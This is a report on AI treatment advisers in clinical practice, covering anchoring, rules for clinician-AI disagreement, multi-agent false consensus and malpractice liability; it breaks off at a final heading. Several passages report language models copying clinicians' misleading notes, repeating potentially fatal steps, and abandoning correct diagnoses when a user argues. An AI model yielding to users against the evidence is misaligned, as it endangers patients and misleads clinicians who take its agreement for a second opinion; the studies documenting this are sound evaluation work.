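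Advice can also arrive during the visit, while the doctor can still ask the patient another question. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The study did not compare advice during the visit with advice given afterward.

None of these studies shows that writing a plan first leads to better decisions. The argument for it is that two opinions are more useful when neither has influenced the other, and people are bad at correcting for that influence. In experiments by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew, although the two overlapped. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The researchers calculated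 that it would usually be better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

### What clinicians type changes the advice

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied the copying problem in 21 configurations of eight language models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analyzed each case alone, then again after reading a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis.

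An expert's notes, which always included the right diagnosis, raised the share of model answers containing that diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, partly because the models copied from the notes. Misleading notes, which left out the right diagnosis, lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11%. A doctor whose notes include a dangerous plan could therefore see the system repeat it and mistake this for a second opinion.

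Arguing with the system is also a poor way to test a plan, because whether the model ends up agreeing is weak evidence of who is right. When a clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned the right one 97% of the time. GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so about 6% or 7% of the time, but when it was wrong and the clinician was right, it accepted the correction only about 27% of the time.

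Lopez and colleagues also tested some remedies. When they added a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading notes, but this did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half the runs. Across all the models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful steps.

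These models are older than the best now on sale, and the study was mainly about diagnosis. A hospital can easily check its own adviser by running the same cases with and without a clinician's plan and counting how often the recommended treatment changes.

### Recording a plan and withholding it

The safest routine for a specialist is to write down a plan and a one-line reason, then give the system the facts of the case without the plan. The facts must include what the patient wants and how fit he is. For the man with stomach cancer, the oncologist should include his breathlessness and his wish to avoid days in hospital, but not her own preference for a single drug. After reading the system's advice, she can share her reasoning and ask what she has missed, but she should treat any change in its advice with caution.

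Withholding the oncologist's plan from the AI system is harder when the system reads the electronic record directly. A recent clinic letter may already name the drug the oncologist intends to give, and a colleague's note may name the one that colleague would choose. The hospital would have to ask the vendor whether the software can leave out the treatment-plan sections of recent notes. If it can't, the hospital should assume that the system had access to the plan and give less weight to advice that agrees with it.

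In the trial by Everett and colleagues, forming an opinion first added about a minute and a half per case among physicians who followed the instructions (723 seconds against 631). For a hospital with 600 cancer patients a year, that comes to about 15 hours of one doctor's time. The treating oncologist should write the plan before the meeting, because having a ten-member board wait while someone wrote it would use more than 150 hours of staff time.

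A generalist who doesn't know which drug to choose gains little from writing down a guess before consulting the system. If the system has tested well for that cancer, it is reasonable for the generalist to consult it first, and the residents who had PULSE from the start did well. The less the hospital trusts the advice, the more it should insist that clinicians write down a plan before seeing it, and a clinician who cannot produce one should call a specialist.

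### When not asking becomes a fault

If consulting an adviser really does raise a generalist's accuracy by 19 points, deciding alone starts to look like refusing to phone a colleague. Some published comparisons seem to support this. Medical Economics describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of those cases. epocrates reports on a paper whose four authors argue that AI alone may soon outperform both physicians and physicians working with AI on several basic medical tasks. Two of the four have commercial positions in autonomous care.

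These comparisons measure how well AI performs alone, mostly in diagnosis. Failing to consult the system harms a patient only if the doctor would have made a better decision with it, which depends on the system's accuracy in similar cases and on how the doctor responds to its advice. A breast cancer specialist who can expect almost no benefit from the system is therefore not at fault for deciding without it. In second-line treatment of stomach cancer, where the system's ranking is untested, a doctor would be easier to criticize for following the ranking than for ignoring it.

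The case for a duty to consult the system is strongest when a clinician is working outside their own field, no specialist is available, and the system has passed a local test on similar patients. Even then, much of the responsibility lies with the hospital, because a doctor on a night shift can't reasonably be expected to consult a system that takes ten minutes per patient if the hospital hasn't made time for it.

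## Who decides when the system and the clinician disagree

A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery. An AI treatment adviser recommends full-dose anticoagulants, drugs that keep clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. The treating physician, Dr. Parker, would give no drug and watch the patient closely.

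*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient and AI adviser. The hospital in the example has used the adviser for more than five years, and the adviser performs about as well as clinicians do. Acute lung clots kill up to 30% of untreated patients, but very small ones may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the decision to the doctor. Philosophers and official bodies have proposed three rules for such a case: follow the system, let the clinician override it, or call in another physician.

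### Following the system

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect AI to become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors. They argue that doctors would then have a prima facie obligation (one that holds unless something outweighs it) to align their verdicts with the system's. This conclusion makes them uneasy because nobody can usefully inspect how such a system reaches its answers, so a doctor who met the obligation would, in their view, violate basic principles of patient-centered medicine.

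Grote and Berens (2020), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, begin with a case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently and are about equally confident. *The Deception of Certainty* explains that philosophers call this peer disagreement, a dispute between two equally competent judges. Grote and Berens suggest that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because developers probably trained and checked it on the opinions of several experts, which would leave the dermatologist outnumbered. They add that it is hard to know how much weight the algorithm deserves without knowing how it reached its answer.

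Arithmetic also supports deferring to the system when it is more accurate overall, because it must then be right more often than the clinician among patients on whom only one of the two is right. The CORA physicians would have done better by always deferring to the software, but the Bangkok clinicians would have done worse, because the panel rejected Watson's treatments more often than theirs. Deferring therefore makes sense only for groups of patients on whom the system has proved more accurate. A clinician who could tell when she was wrong and the system was right would do better still, but the CORA physicians were not very good at that.

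Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of AI superiority are often inflated. Their objection is stronger for cancer treatment than for diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has far outscored generalist physicians on hard diagnostic cases, but GatorOnco only matched the oncologists at its own hospital, and the best model tested on published colorectal cancer cases agreed with the treating doctors about a third of the time. The lung-clot case can't settle the matter because its adviser is only as good as a clinician, while Bjerring and Busch's argument assumes an adviser that is better than one.

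Pozzi and colleagues also object that judging by accuracy leaves out much of what a doctor knows. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants. Bjerring and Busch allow that practical know-how can excuse a doctor who departs from the system's advice, but they expect her to justify the departure. Pozzi and colleagues reply that this treats a trained clinical eye as second-rate. The demand seems fair only if the hospital has shown that the system does better than doctors with similar patients. The patient's fear of bleeding isn't know-how, though, because Dr. Parker can write it down and enter it into the system.

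### Letting the clinician override

Official bodies mostly favor the clinician. In its 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization asks that clinicians be able to override AI decisions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. That duty is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) called in its 2024 principles for a human who can override the output, "with few exceptions". The AMA has since adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker.

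The main argument for this rule concerns responsibility. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that only a moral agent can bear responsibility for a treatment, and that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and answer for the result. AI systems do none of these. A more practical version of the argument is that somebody has to explain the decision to the family if the patient bleeds, and a regulator has to be able to discipline somebody if the decision was careless.

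Pozzi and colleagues object that the official texts don't specify when a clinician should override the system, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could discard good advice. As an example of the danger, they cite a 2015 accident at Alton Towers, an English theme park, where five people were seriously injured after a person overruled the Smiler roller coaster's computerized safety system. They concede that similar incidents with medical AI are largely undocumented.

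The roller coaster is a better comparison for a warning that a dose is ten times too high or that a patient is allergic to the drug than for the lung clot, where it works poorly because several treatments are defensible. A hospital could reasonably require a second person to check before anyone overrides such a warning.

They also claim that the override rule leaves no room for a middle course, but nothing in the American, WHO or EU wording prevents one. A clinician who may reject advice may also use part of it, so Dr. Parker could settle on a short course of anticoagulants after seeing the adviser's recommendation.

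A compromise between the clinician's choice and the AI adviser's isn't automatically the best treatment. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a way to combine two opinions by adding each side's probabilities and rescaling them. Suppose Dr. Parker gives monitoring a 70% chance of being best, a short course 20% and a full dose 10%, while the adviser gives them 10%, 20% and 70%. The combined figures are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the short course ranks last even though it is the middle option. It may still be right for this patient because it carries less bleeding risk than the full dose, but not because it falls between the two opinions.

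### Calling in a second physician

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement" that requires another physician's opinion when an AI system's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge. They argue that two doctors can exchange reasons, learn from each other and share responsibility for the decision as equals, which a doctor and a machine cannot do. They wrote the rule for diagnosis, but Pozzi and colleagues note that it extends easily to treatment.

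Pozzi and colleagues object that a lung clot needs prompt treatment and that waiting for a colleague could harm the patient. This is less convincing here because Dr. Parker wants to monitor a stable patient, which leaves time for a phone call. They also object that the colleague might propose a third treatment, such as a clot-dissolving drug, and leave everyone more confused. But they say doctors use those drugs only in exceptional cases, so that suggestion would be easy to challenge. The colleague could well have the same biases as Dr. Parker, though, particularly if they trained together.

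The colleague will be more useful if Dr. Parker describes the patient and the options without saying which option the software recommended. Otherwise, the colleague may side with her out of loyalty or with the software out of caution.

Most hospitals can spare the time for second opinions. At a hospital with 120 disagreements a year, second opinions of 20 minutes each would take 40 hours of specialists' time, far less than sending every case back to the tumor board.

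### Why several AI agents are not a second opinion

A hospital short of specialists might be tempted to get its second opinion from a multi-agent AI system instead. In such a system, several AI agents, often copies of one model with different instructions, play the parts of specialists, discuss the case and report a joint conclusion that looks like a tumor board's.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined how six multi-agent systems reached their answers in 14,400 runs on medical questions, some with images. In 98% of the runs, agents repeated their initial views instead of going back to the evidence. In 29%, an agent's assigned role had undue influence on the final answer, and in 5%, the group suppressed a correct minority view. In one run, an agent chose the right answer but misread a specimen label as a surgical clamp,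 and the later discussion built on the misreading.

An AI auditor counted these failures. Medical experts who checked 400 of its judgments found six missed failures and 48 false alarms, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. Even so, the pattern is consistent with the *AI Consilium* study, in which simulated panels almost always ended in unanimous agreement.

Agreement among advisers is good evidence only when they make different mistakes. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time. All three will be wrong on 0.8% of patients if their errors are unrelated, but on 20% if they are copies of one model and make the same errors, and the screen will show a unanimous recommendation each time.

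*When the Algorithm Speaks First* argues that a doctor's errors are mostly individual, while a model's errors affect whole groups of patients at every hospital that runs it. This slightly overstates doctors' independence, since they learn from the same textbooks and teachers. But a colleague can also examine the patient and notice something that nobody entered into the system.

*New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* suggests pairing two systems built with different methods or training data. This would be better than using two copies of one system, although competing models probably learn from many of the same papers and guidelines. A hospital can check how independent two systems are by counting how often both recommend the same unacceptable treatment in its graded cases.

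### Useful disagreement and false confirmation

Pozzi and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat disagreement as something to get rid of, as all three rules do. They argue, without offering data, that a disagreement may show that the evidence is uncertain and can prompt a doctor to reconsider, repeat a test or change a dose. Some data do support their view, since contrary advice led the CORA physicians to correct many of their mistakes. But disagreement with a weak system mostly produces extra work and a few new mistakes.

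They also warn about false confirmation, in which the system agrees with a clinician who is wrong. This triggers no second opinion under Kempt and Nagel's rule, and it can make the clinician more confident. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes clinicians deciding whether to give a patient fluids or drugs to raise blood pressure. Several became more confident when the AI's information matched their existing plan, and one said it gave "a little reassurance". Such reassurance is reasonable if the system is usually right and its errors are independent of the clinician's.

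Pozzi and colleagues conclude from this that requiring a check only when the clinician and the system disagree is unwarranted, because nobody knows in advance which is right. A small calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose a specialist and a system each choose between two treatments for the same 600 patients. Each picks the worse treatment for 60 patients, and 30 patients are in both groups.

| | Patients | Specialist wrong | Chance that a check finds her error |
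|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 60 | 30 | 1 in 2 |
| They agree | 540 | 30 | 1 in 18 |

Half of the clinician's mistakes are in cases where she and the system agree, so the warning about false confirmation is justified. But checking a disagreement is nine times as likely to uncover a mistake as checking an agreement. A hospital with limited time should check the disagreements and a small random sample of the rest.

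The article ends by rejecting any standard protocol for all disagreements. This is a sound objection to a rule that always favors the same side. But a hospital still needs a default, because the patient in the emergency department will either get the drug tonight or not. Keeping the disagreement open amounts to following Dr. Parker's plan, since the patient gets no drug in the meantime. A protocol can also require the responses that Pozzi and colleagues recommend, such as gathering more evidence, repeating a test or referring the patient, without dictating the treatment.

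### What clinicians say they would do

Hantel, Walsh and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence*, asked 204 American oncologists to imagine that an approved AI model had chosen a different drug regimen from the one they planned to recommend. The most common answer, from 75 of them (36.8%), was to present both options and let the patient decide.

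Hantel said in Healio's *Oncology leaders call for ‘ethical deployment’ and ‘responsible use’ of AI* that this showed many physicians were unsure how to act. That may be so, but offering a patient two reasonable regimens is also ordinary good practice. Offering both is a mistake when they differ because somebody left out a kidney test, since no patient can be expected to work that out. Of the oncologists who thought patients didn't need to be able to explain such a model, about a third would still have left the choice to the patient.

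The odds of switching to the AI's choice were about three times as high for oncologists at academic hospitals as for those elsewhere. Oncologists at academic hospitals also seemed more willing to leave the decision to the patient, but that result (P = 0.02) narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold of 0.017. The survey ran from November 2022 to July 2023, when few oncologists had used a language model at work, so attitudes may have changed since.

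German medical students gave a different answer. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm in a treatment decision, and 8.4% favored the algorithm. About 30% agreed that the patient should choose. (They rated each statement separately, so the figures overlap.)

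Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical cancer patients and the output of a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the algorithm as much weight as their own judgment, and its influence did not fall much when the two conflicted. However, the study tested risk estimates, and a doctor can compromise between two estimates more easily than between two treatments.

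The Shared CAIRE project in Britain came closer to a real consultation. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes how 21 National Health Service clinicians saw actors playing patients who might need insulin or a caesarean section. The researchers wrote the mock AI's advice, and some of it contradicted clinical guidance. In one scenario, it recommended a vaginal birth for a woman with a vertical scar from an earlier caesarean, although such a scar is a recognized reason to avoid one. The obstetrician said afterward, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot."

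Lawton and colleagues take such reactions as a sign that clinicians may follow advice against their better judgment, partly to protect themselves from blame. Some of their evidence doesn't fit this well. One diabetes doctor would have continued with lifestyle changes but felt pressed to start insulin, and another was "bewildered" by advice in the same scenario, yet that advice matched clinical guidance. Discomfort is therefore weak evidence of which side is right, and a hospital shouldn't tell doctors to trust their unease. The white paper also reports how the clinicians felt, but not how many followed the wrong advice.

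The clinicians generally preferred a version that displayed relevant facts and risks without recommending anything. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to use only that kind of software until product liability law changes. This would avoid many open disagreements, but it would take away most of the benefit for a generalist who has no plan to compare with the facts. It also doesn't remove all the pressure to agree, since one doctor who used the version without recommendations felt guilty about disagreeing.

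Their advice that hospitals should not treat an AI tool as a senior colleague is easier to accept. Doctors don't agree on its rank. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some clinicians who checked doubtful moles with AI compared it to a more expert colleague, others to an equal or a junior. A written statement that nobody has to defer to the tool would at least give a resident something to cite when disagreeing with it.

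### Five doctors and Watson's screen

At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, patients sat with five doctors and Watson's screen, so they could see when the doctors and the software disagreed. Uhn Lee, who ran the program, told reporters in a story published by Scientific American that the screen had weakened the custom of deferring to the most senior doctor. Junior doctors could point to the survival rate displayed beside a recommended treatment. Patients could also take away a packet with the possible treatments and supporting articles, and some might then disagree with their doctors.

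This has advantages, because the doctors have to give their reasons aloud and the patient can add facts or preferences before anyone decides. But a resident who used to defer to the professor may now defer to the system. A survival rate also looks more decisive than a senior doctor's remark that the patient is too frail for the drug, even when the rate comes from a trial that excluded frail patients. Still, Gil's board passed over Watson's top choice for more than half of the stomach cancer patients Choi and colleagues studied.

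Lee and Lee (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams*, surveyed 285 patients at "G Hospital", evidently Gil. Of the patients whose team used Watson, 86.8% had a better opinion of the hospital afterwards, compared with 71.2% of those whose team did not. The Watson group also rated the explanations slightly higher (9.53 out of 10, compared with 9.24).

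Doctors chose whether to use Watson, and a smaller share of the Watson group had stage IV cancer, so the better results may not be due to the software. The survey didn't cover disagreements, and patients can be satisfied even when they received the worse treatment. A hospital that copies the arrangement should display the same kinds of facts about the doctors' preferred option as about the system's, and settle factual disputes before the patient comes in.

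### Sorting disagreements by their source

Pozzi and colleagues' most useful suggestion is that the right response depends on why the system and the clinician disagree. They distinguish disagreements over evidence, over how to weigh it, and over values. A hospital can turn these distinctions into a test that a busy clinician can apply.

| Source | How to recognize it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The recommendation changes when someone adds or corrects a fact | Correct the record, or order the missing test |
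| Different weighing of risks | Both sides have the same facts but estimate the benefits or harms differently | Look for trials of similar patients, and ask a colleague |
| Different values | The estimates are close, but the choices differ | Ask the patient |

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the clinician should run the case two or three times before concluding that a new fact changed the result. Rerunning the case is more reliable than asking the model to explain the disagreement, because the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the answer. The clinician should add facts rather than arguments for her own plan, since some models change their answer to match the user's view.

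AI treatment advice can include value judgments that go unnoticed. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* points out that most algorithms recommend whatever maximizes life expectancy, while a patient may care more about avoiding pain. In the lung-clot case, Pozzi and colleagues suggest that both sides may be cautious, since the adviser's recommendation guards against another clot and Dr. Parker wants to guard against a bleed.

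Some disagreements don't involve a mistake. Pathologists interviewed for *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* distinguish a discrepancy, a difference of professional opinion, from an error, a failure to meet the expected standard. When the same discrepancy keeps recurring, a board can make one decision for all similar patients. In the Qingdao stomach cancer study, a single decision to keep using the S-1 combination that Watson lacked would have settled about half the disagreements. A board should revisit such a decision when new trials appear.

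### A default and a procedure

The treating clinician should decide by default, because she can examine the patient and has to answer for the result. But if local tests show that the system is usually right when it disagrees with clinicians about a certain group of patients, she should get a colleague's agreement before overriding it. If the tests show that it is usually wrong in such cases, or if nobody has tested that group, she can override it with a one-line reason in the notes. A clinician with no plan of her own should call a specialist rather than accept the system's answer by default.

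Before deciding, the clinician should check what information the system had, find the source of the disagreement, look for new evidence, consult a colleague or the board if time allows, and ask the patient about any question of values. She should then record the reason for her decision.

In the lung clot case, Dr. Parker first checks the inputs. Pozzi and colleagues write that the adviser compared the patient with others who were stable and "overall healthy", but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. Dr. Parker makes sure both are in the record and runs the case again. If the recommendation changes to monitoring, the disagreement is over.

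Suppose it doesn't change. She asks a second radiologist to read the scan, because very small clots are easy to misread, and orders an ultrasound of the legs to look for other clots that could travel to the lungs. A clot in the leg would be a strong reason to move toward the adviser's recommendation. Blood tests show how well the kidneys are working and whether the patient is anemic. While she waits, she phones a clotting specialist. If the patient deteriorates before the specialist calls back, the clinician decides without the specialist's advice.

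Now suppose the tests find nothing new and everyone accepts the same estimates, which are invented for this example. Over three months, full-dose treatment would cut the risk of another clot from 4% to 1% and raise the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 4%. Medical knowledge can't settle that choice. The patient has had a bad experience with anticoagulants and may well prefer monitoring, while someone who has watched a relative die of a lung clot might choose the drug. Dr. Parker writes: "Full-dose anticoagulation considered. Leg scan clear, previous gut bleed, patient prefers monitoring. Review tomorrow."

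The oncologist treating the 71-year-old man with stomach cancer favors a single drug, but the AI adviser ranks a two-drug combination first. She has more time to decide than Dr. Parker, since second-line chemotherapy can usually wait a few days. She first checks whether anyone entered the patient's breathlessness and his wish to avoid days in hospital. If entering them moves the single drug to the top, the disagreement is resolved.

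If the adviser still ranks the combination first, she reads the entry criteria of the trial that supports it to see whether a man in his condition could have joined. She also finds out why he is breathless. If the cause is anemia, a transfusion may make him fit enough for two drugs, and the new evidence would then favor the adviser's choice. If the cause is a failing heart, her case for the single drug gets stronger.

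*The Role of Artificial Intelligence on Tumor Boards* describes boards that often meet weekly, so if the clinician still doubts the medical facts, she can take the case to the next meeting. She shouldn't take it there merely because the patient values his time at home. How much that time matters is for him to decide, and he can do so only if she tells him roughly how much longer he might live with the combination and how many more days he would spend in the clinic. If he chooses the single drug, her note should give his reason as well as hers, so that whoever later reviews the hospital's overrides doesn't count his preference as her mistake.

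## How malpractice law bears on overriding the system

A hospital can give its clinicians the final decision, but it can't guarantee that a court will accept what they decide. If the 71-year-old man with stomach cancer receives the single drug his oncologist prefers and dies within weeks, his family may ask why she rejected the treatment the software ranked first. Knowing that she could face that question in a lawsuit can influence which treatment she chooses.

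### What a patient has to prove

Most malpractice claims allege negligence, which means the patient must show that the clinician owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused an injury. Duty is seldom in doubt once a doctor has taken on a patient, so the dispute is usually about the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the same circumstances. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American courts traditionally judged this by what doctors customarily do, and that some now ask more broadly what a "reasonable physician" would do. Each side brings its own medical experts, and a lay jury decides whom to believe.

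Causation can be hard to prove in advanced cancer. The man's family would have to show that the two-drug combination would probably have prevented the harm, but many patients with his disease die soon on either treatment.

The standard of care can also change as AI spreads. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, argue that once guidelines include a well-tested tool, a clinician who unreasonably ignores it could face criticism. A clinician who adopts a poorly tested tool too early could also be negligent.

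Courts have said little so far about AI advice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice cases settle outside the public record and that the rest take years. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one that reached court, an Alabama wrongful-death case over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. A hospital should check its own contract for the same clause.

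### Following or overriding, right or wrong

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician followed it | Little exposure for anyone | The clinician, if a careful colleague would have noticed the error; the hospital, if it never tested the system or left no time for checking; the developer, if the product was defective |
| Clinician overrode it | Mainly the clinician, because the record shows that she had the better option and refused it | Little exposure, unless the treatment she chose instead was careless |

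Santangelo and colleagues describe three versions of the top right cell, and a real case could combine them. For example, a system might misread a laboratory value and recommend a dose that is plainly too high, and an oncologist whose clinic gives her two minutes per patient might accept it.

The table is simpler than real treatment decisions, where often nobody can tell whether the advice was right. In the lung-clot example, whose figures are invented, four in 100 patients whom Dr. Parker only monitored would have another clot. In those four cases, the adviser's recommendation of anticoagulants would look right afterward, even if monitoring had been the better choice.

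### Mock juries and missed scans

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have turned to mock juries. The best-known experiments are about reading images, not choosing treatments. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the first in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 laypeople considered two lawsuits, one against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and the other against one who had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rates.

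In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when they heard nothing about AI, and 50% did when told the AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected the finding, 72.9% sided with the patient. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a figure of 78.7% for the same disagreement in the chest case, which involved a missed lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, contradicting a correct AI therefore raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 points. Agreeing with a mistaken AI lowered it by about six, a difference that could easily be chance if each version had around 260 participants.

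In the Brown University study, fewer participants sided with the patient when they knew the AI's error rate. Bernstein suggests that people who learn that AI makes mistakes have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. That is plausible, but the study's clearest figure concerns a radiologist who agreed with the AI. When both had missed a bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Participants may have decided that it was reasonable to rely on an all-clear from both the radiologist and the AI.

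The same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026, with 282 participants and the same brain bleed. In one version the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterward. Both radiologists wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found that the first had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the second. (Penn State's release calls this "almost 50% more likely", but the percentages work out to about 40%.)

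The second radiologist's 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier study for a radiologist who had no AI, so a second look may remove most of the penalty. But the researchers changed two things at once, so participants may have valued the independent first reading or just the extra care. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

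A clinician who writes down a treatment plan, reads the system's advice and then reconsiders follows a similar routine. The experiment gives a hospital a modest legal reason to prefer that order, in addition to the clinical reasons.

### What carries over to treatment

The 72.9% figure is probably too pessimistic for an oncologist who rejects the system's recommendation, at least when guidelines accept both treatments. She may only have weighed the risks differently, and two oncologists can choose different drugs for the same patient without either being careless. A radiologist who rejects a correct finding, such as a bleed on a scan, has missed a fact that everyone knows by the time of a trial.

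In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 American adults about physicians' responses to AI treatment advice. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

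Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 and reported the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). The table groups American respondents' average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the physician gave | Did the AI recommend it? | 2020 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
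| Standard | No, the physician overrode it | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No, the physician overrode it | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The AI's backing raised ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised them by 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasize that the overall pattern held up. It did, but the effect of the AI's backing was only about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. Attitudes may have changed, or the two survey companies may have recruited different sorts of people.

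An oncologist who overrides unusual AI advice to give standard care seems to run little extra legal risk. In the 2023 survey, physicians who did this received ratings statistically equivalent to those of physicians who accepted the unusual advice. The physician at greatest legal risk was the one who gave a nonstandard dose that the AI had not recommended. If guidelines accept both the single drug and the combination for the man with stomach cancer, his oncologist would be giving standard care with either one, and she could find experts to testify that they would have done the same. However, neither survey tested a choice between two standard treatments.

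These participants also had an easier task than a jury because they heard no opposing experts, did not deliberate, and knew that the physician's decision had caused the harm. Their ratings show which decisions look worse, but not how often a patient would win.

### How fear of a suit changes care

Defensive medicine is care that a clinician gives mainly to avoid being sued. Grayson Baird, a researcher on the radiology studies, warned radiologists in Penn State's release that if they wrongly disagree with AI, it "will be used against you". A radiologist who accepts a false alarm risks much less. The false alarm leads to another scan, its cost, and some anxious days for the patient.

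A defensive treatment decision can do more harm than an extra scan. The oncologist could send the case back to the tumor board for no medical reason, or give a breathless man two drugs because the system ranks them first. In either case, she would not be using her full authority to override the system.

In the Bangkok comparison, clinicians who always accepted Watson's choice out of fear of liability would have made treatment worse for more patients than they made it better for. If a system were usually right when it disagreed with clinicians, the same fear would help patients, but it would still be a poor way to choose their treatment.

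Fear can also mislead clinicians about their own interests. Tobia and colleagues point out that legal risk depends on two things, the chance that the patient comes to harm and the chance that a court then blames the clinician. As a rough illustration, take the brain-bleed figures of 73% after an override and 50% after agreement with the system. If following the advice would harm 10% of patients and overriding it 6%, the legal risks are:

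$$0.10 \times 0.50 = 5.0\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.06 \times 0.73 = 4.4\%$$

On these figures, overriding the system is legally safer whenever it cuts the chance of harm by more than about a third, even though juries judge overrides more harshly. The calculation assumes that every injured patient sues, and it uses percentages from radiology. Still, it suggests that the legal case for deferring to the system is strongest in close calls, where the patient's own wishes should often decide.

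### A liability shield for doctors

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product to be responsible for its harmful errors. These proposals go further than the association's earlier position, reported by Medical Economics, that physician liability for AI should be limited and follow existing malpractice law.

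The association's best argument concerns errors a doctor can't see. A system may recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check what data it used. It seems unfair to blame her for the error. But "as intended" is ambiguous, since the intended use of a treatment adviser includes a clinician's judgment of its advice. A broad reading would protect doctors who approved bad recommendations without thinking, and would leave a patient with no one to sue if the developer's license ruled out a claim against the developer.

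The proposal also does little for clinicians who override the system. If a clinician rejects good advice and the patient is harmed, the AI product did not cause the injury, so the shield as Bettelheim describes it would probably not cover her. A law that protected doctors only when they followed the software would give them even more reason to defer to it. A better shield would also cover clinicians who had a reasonable basis for overriding.

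### Making developers and hospitals answer

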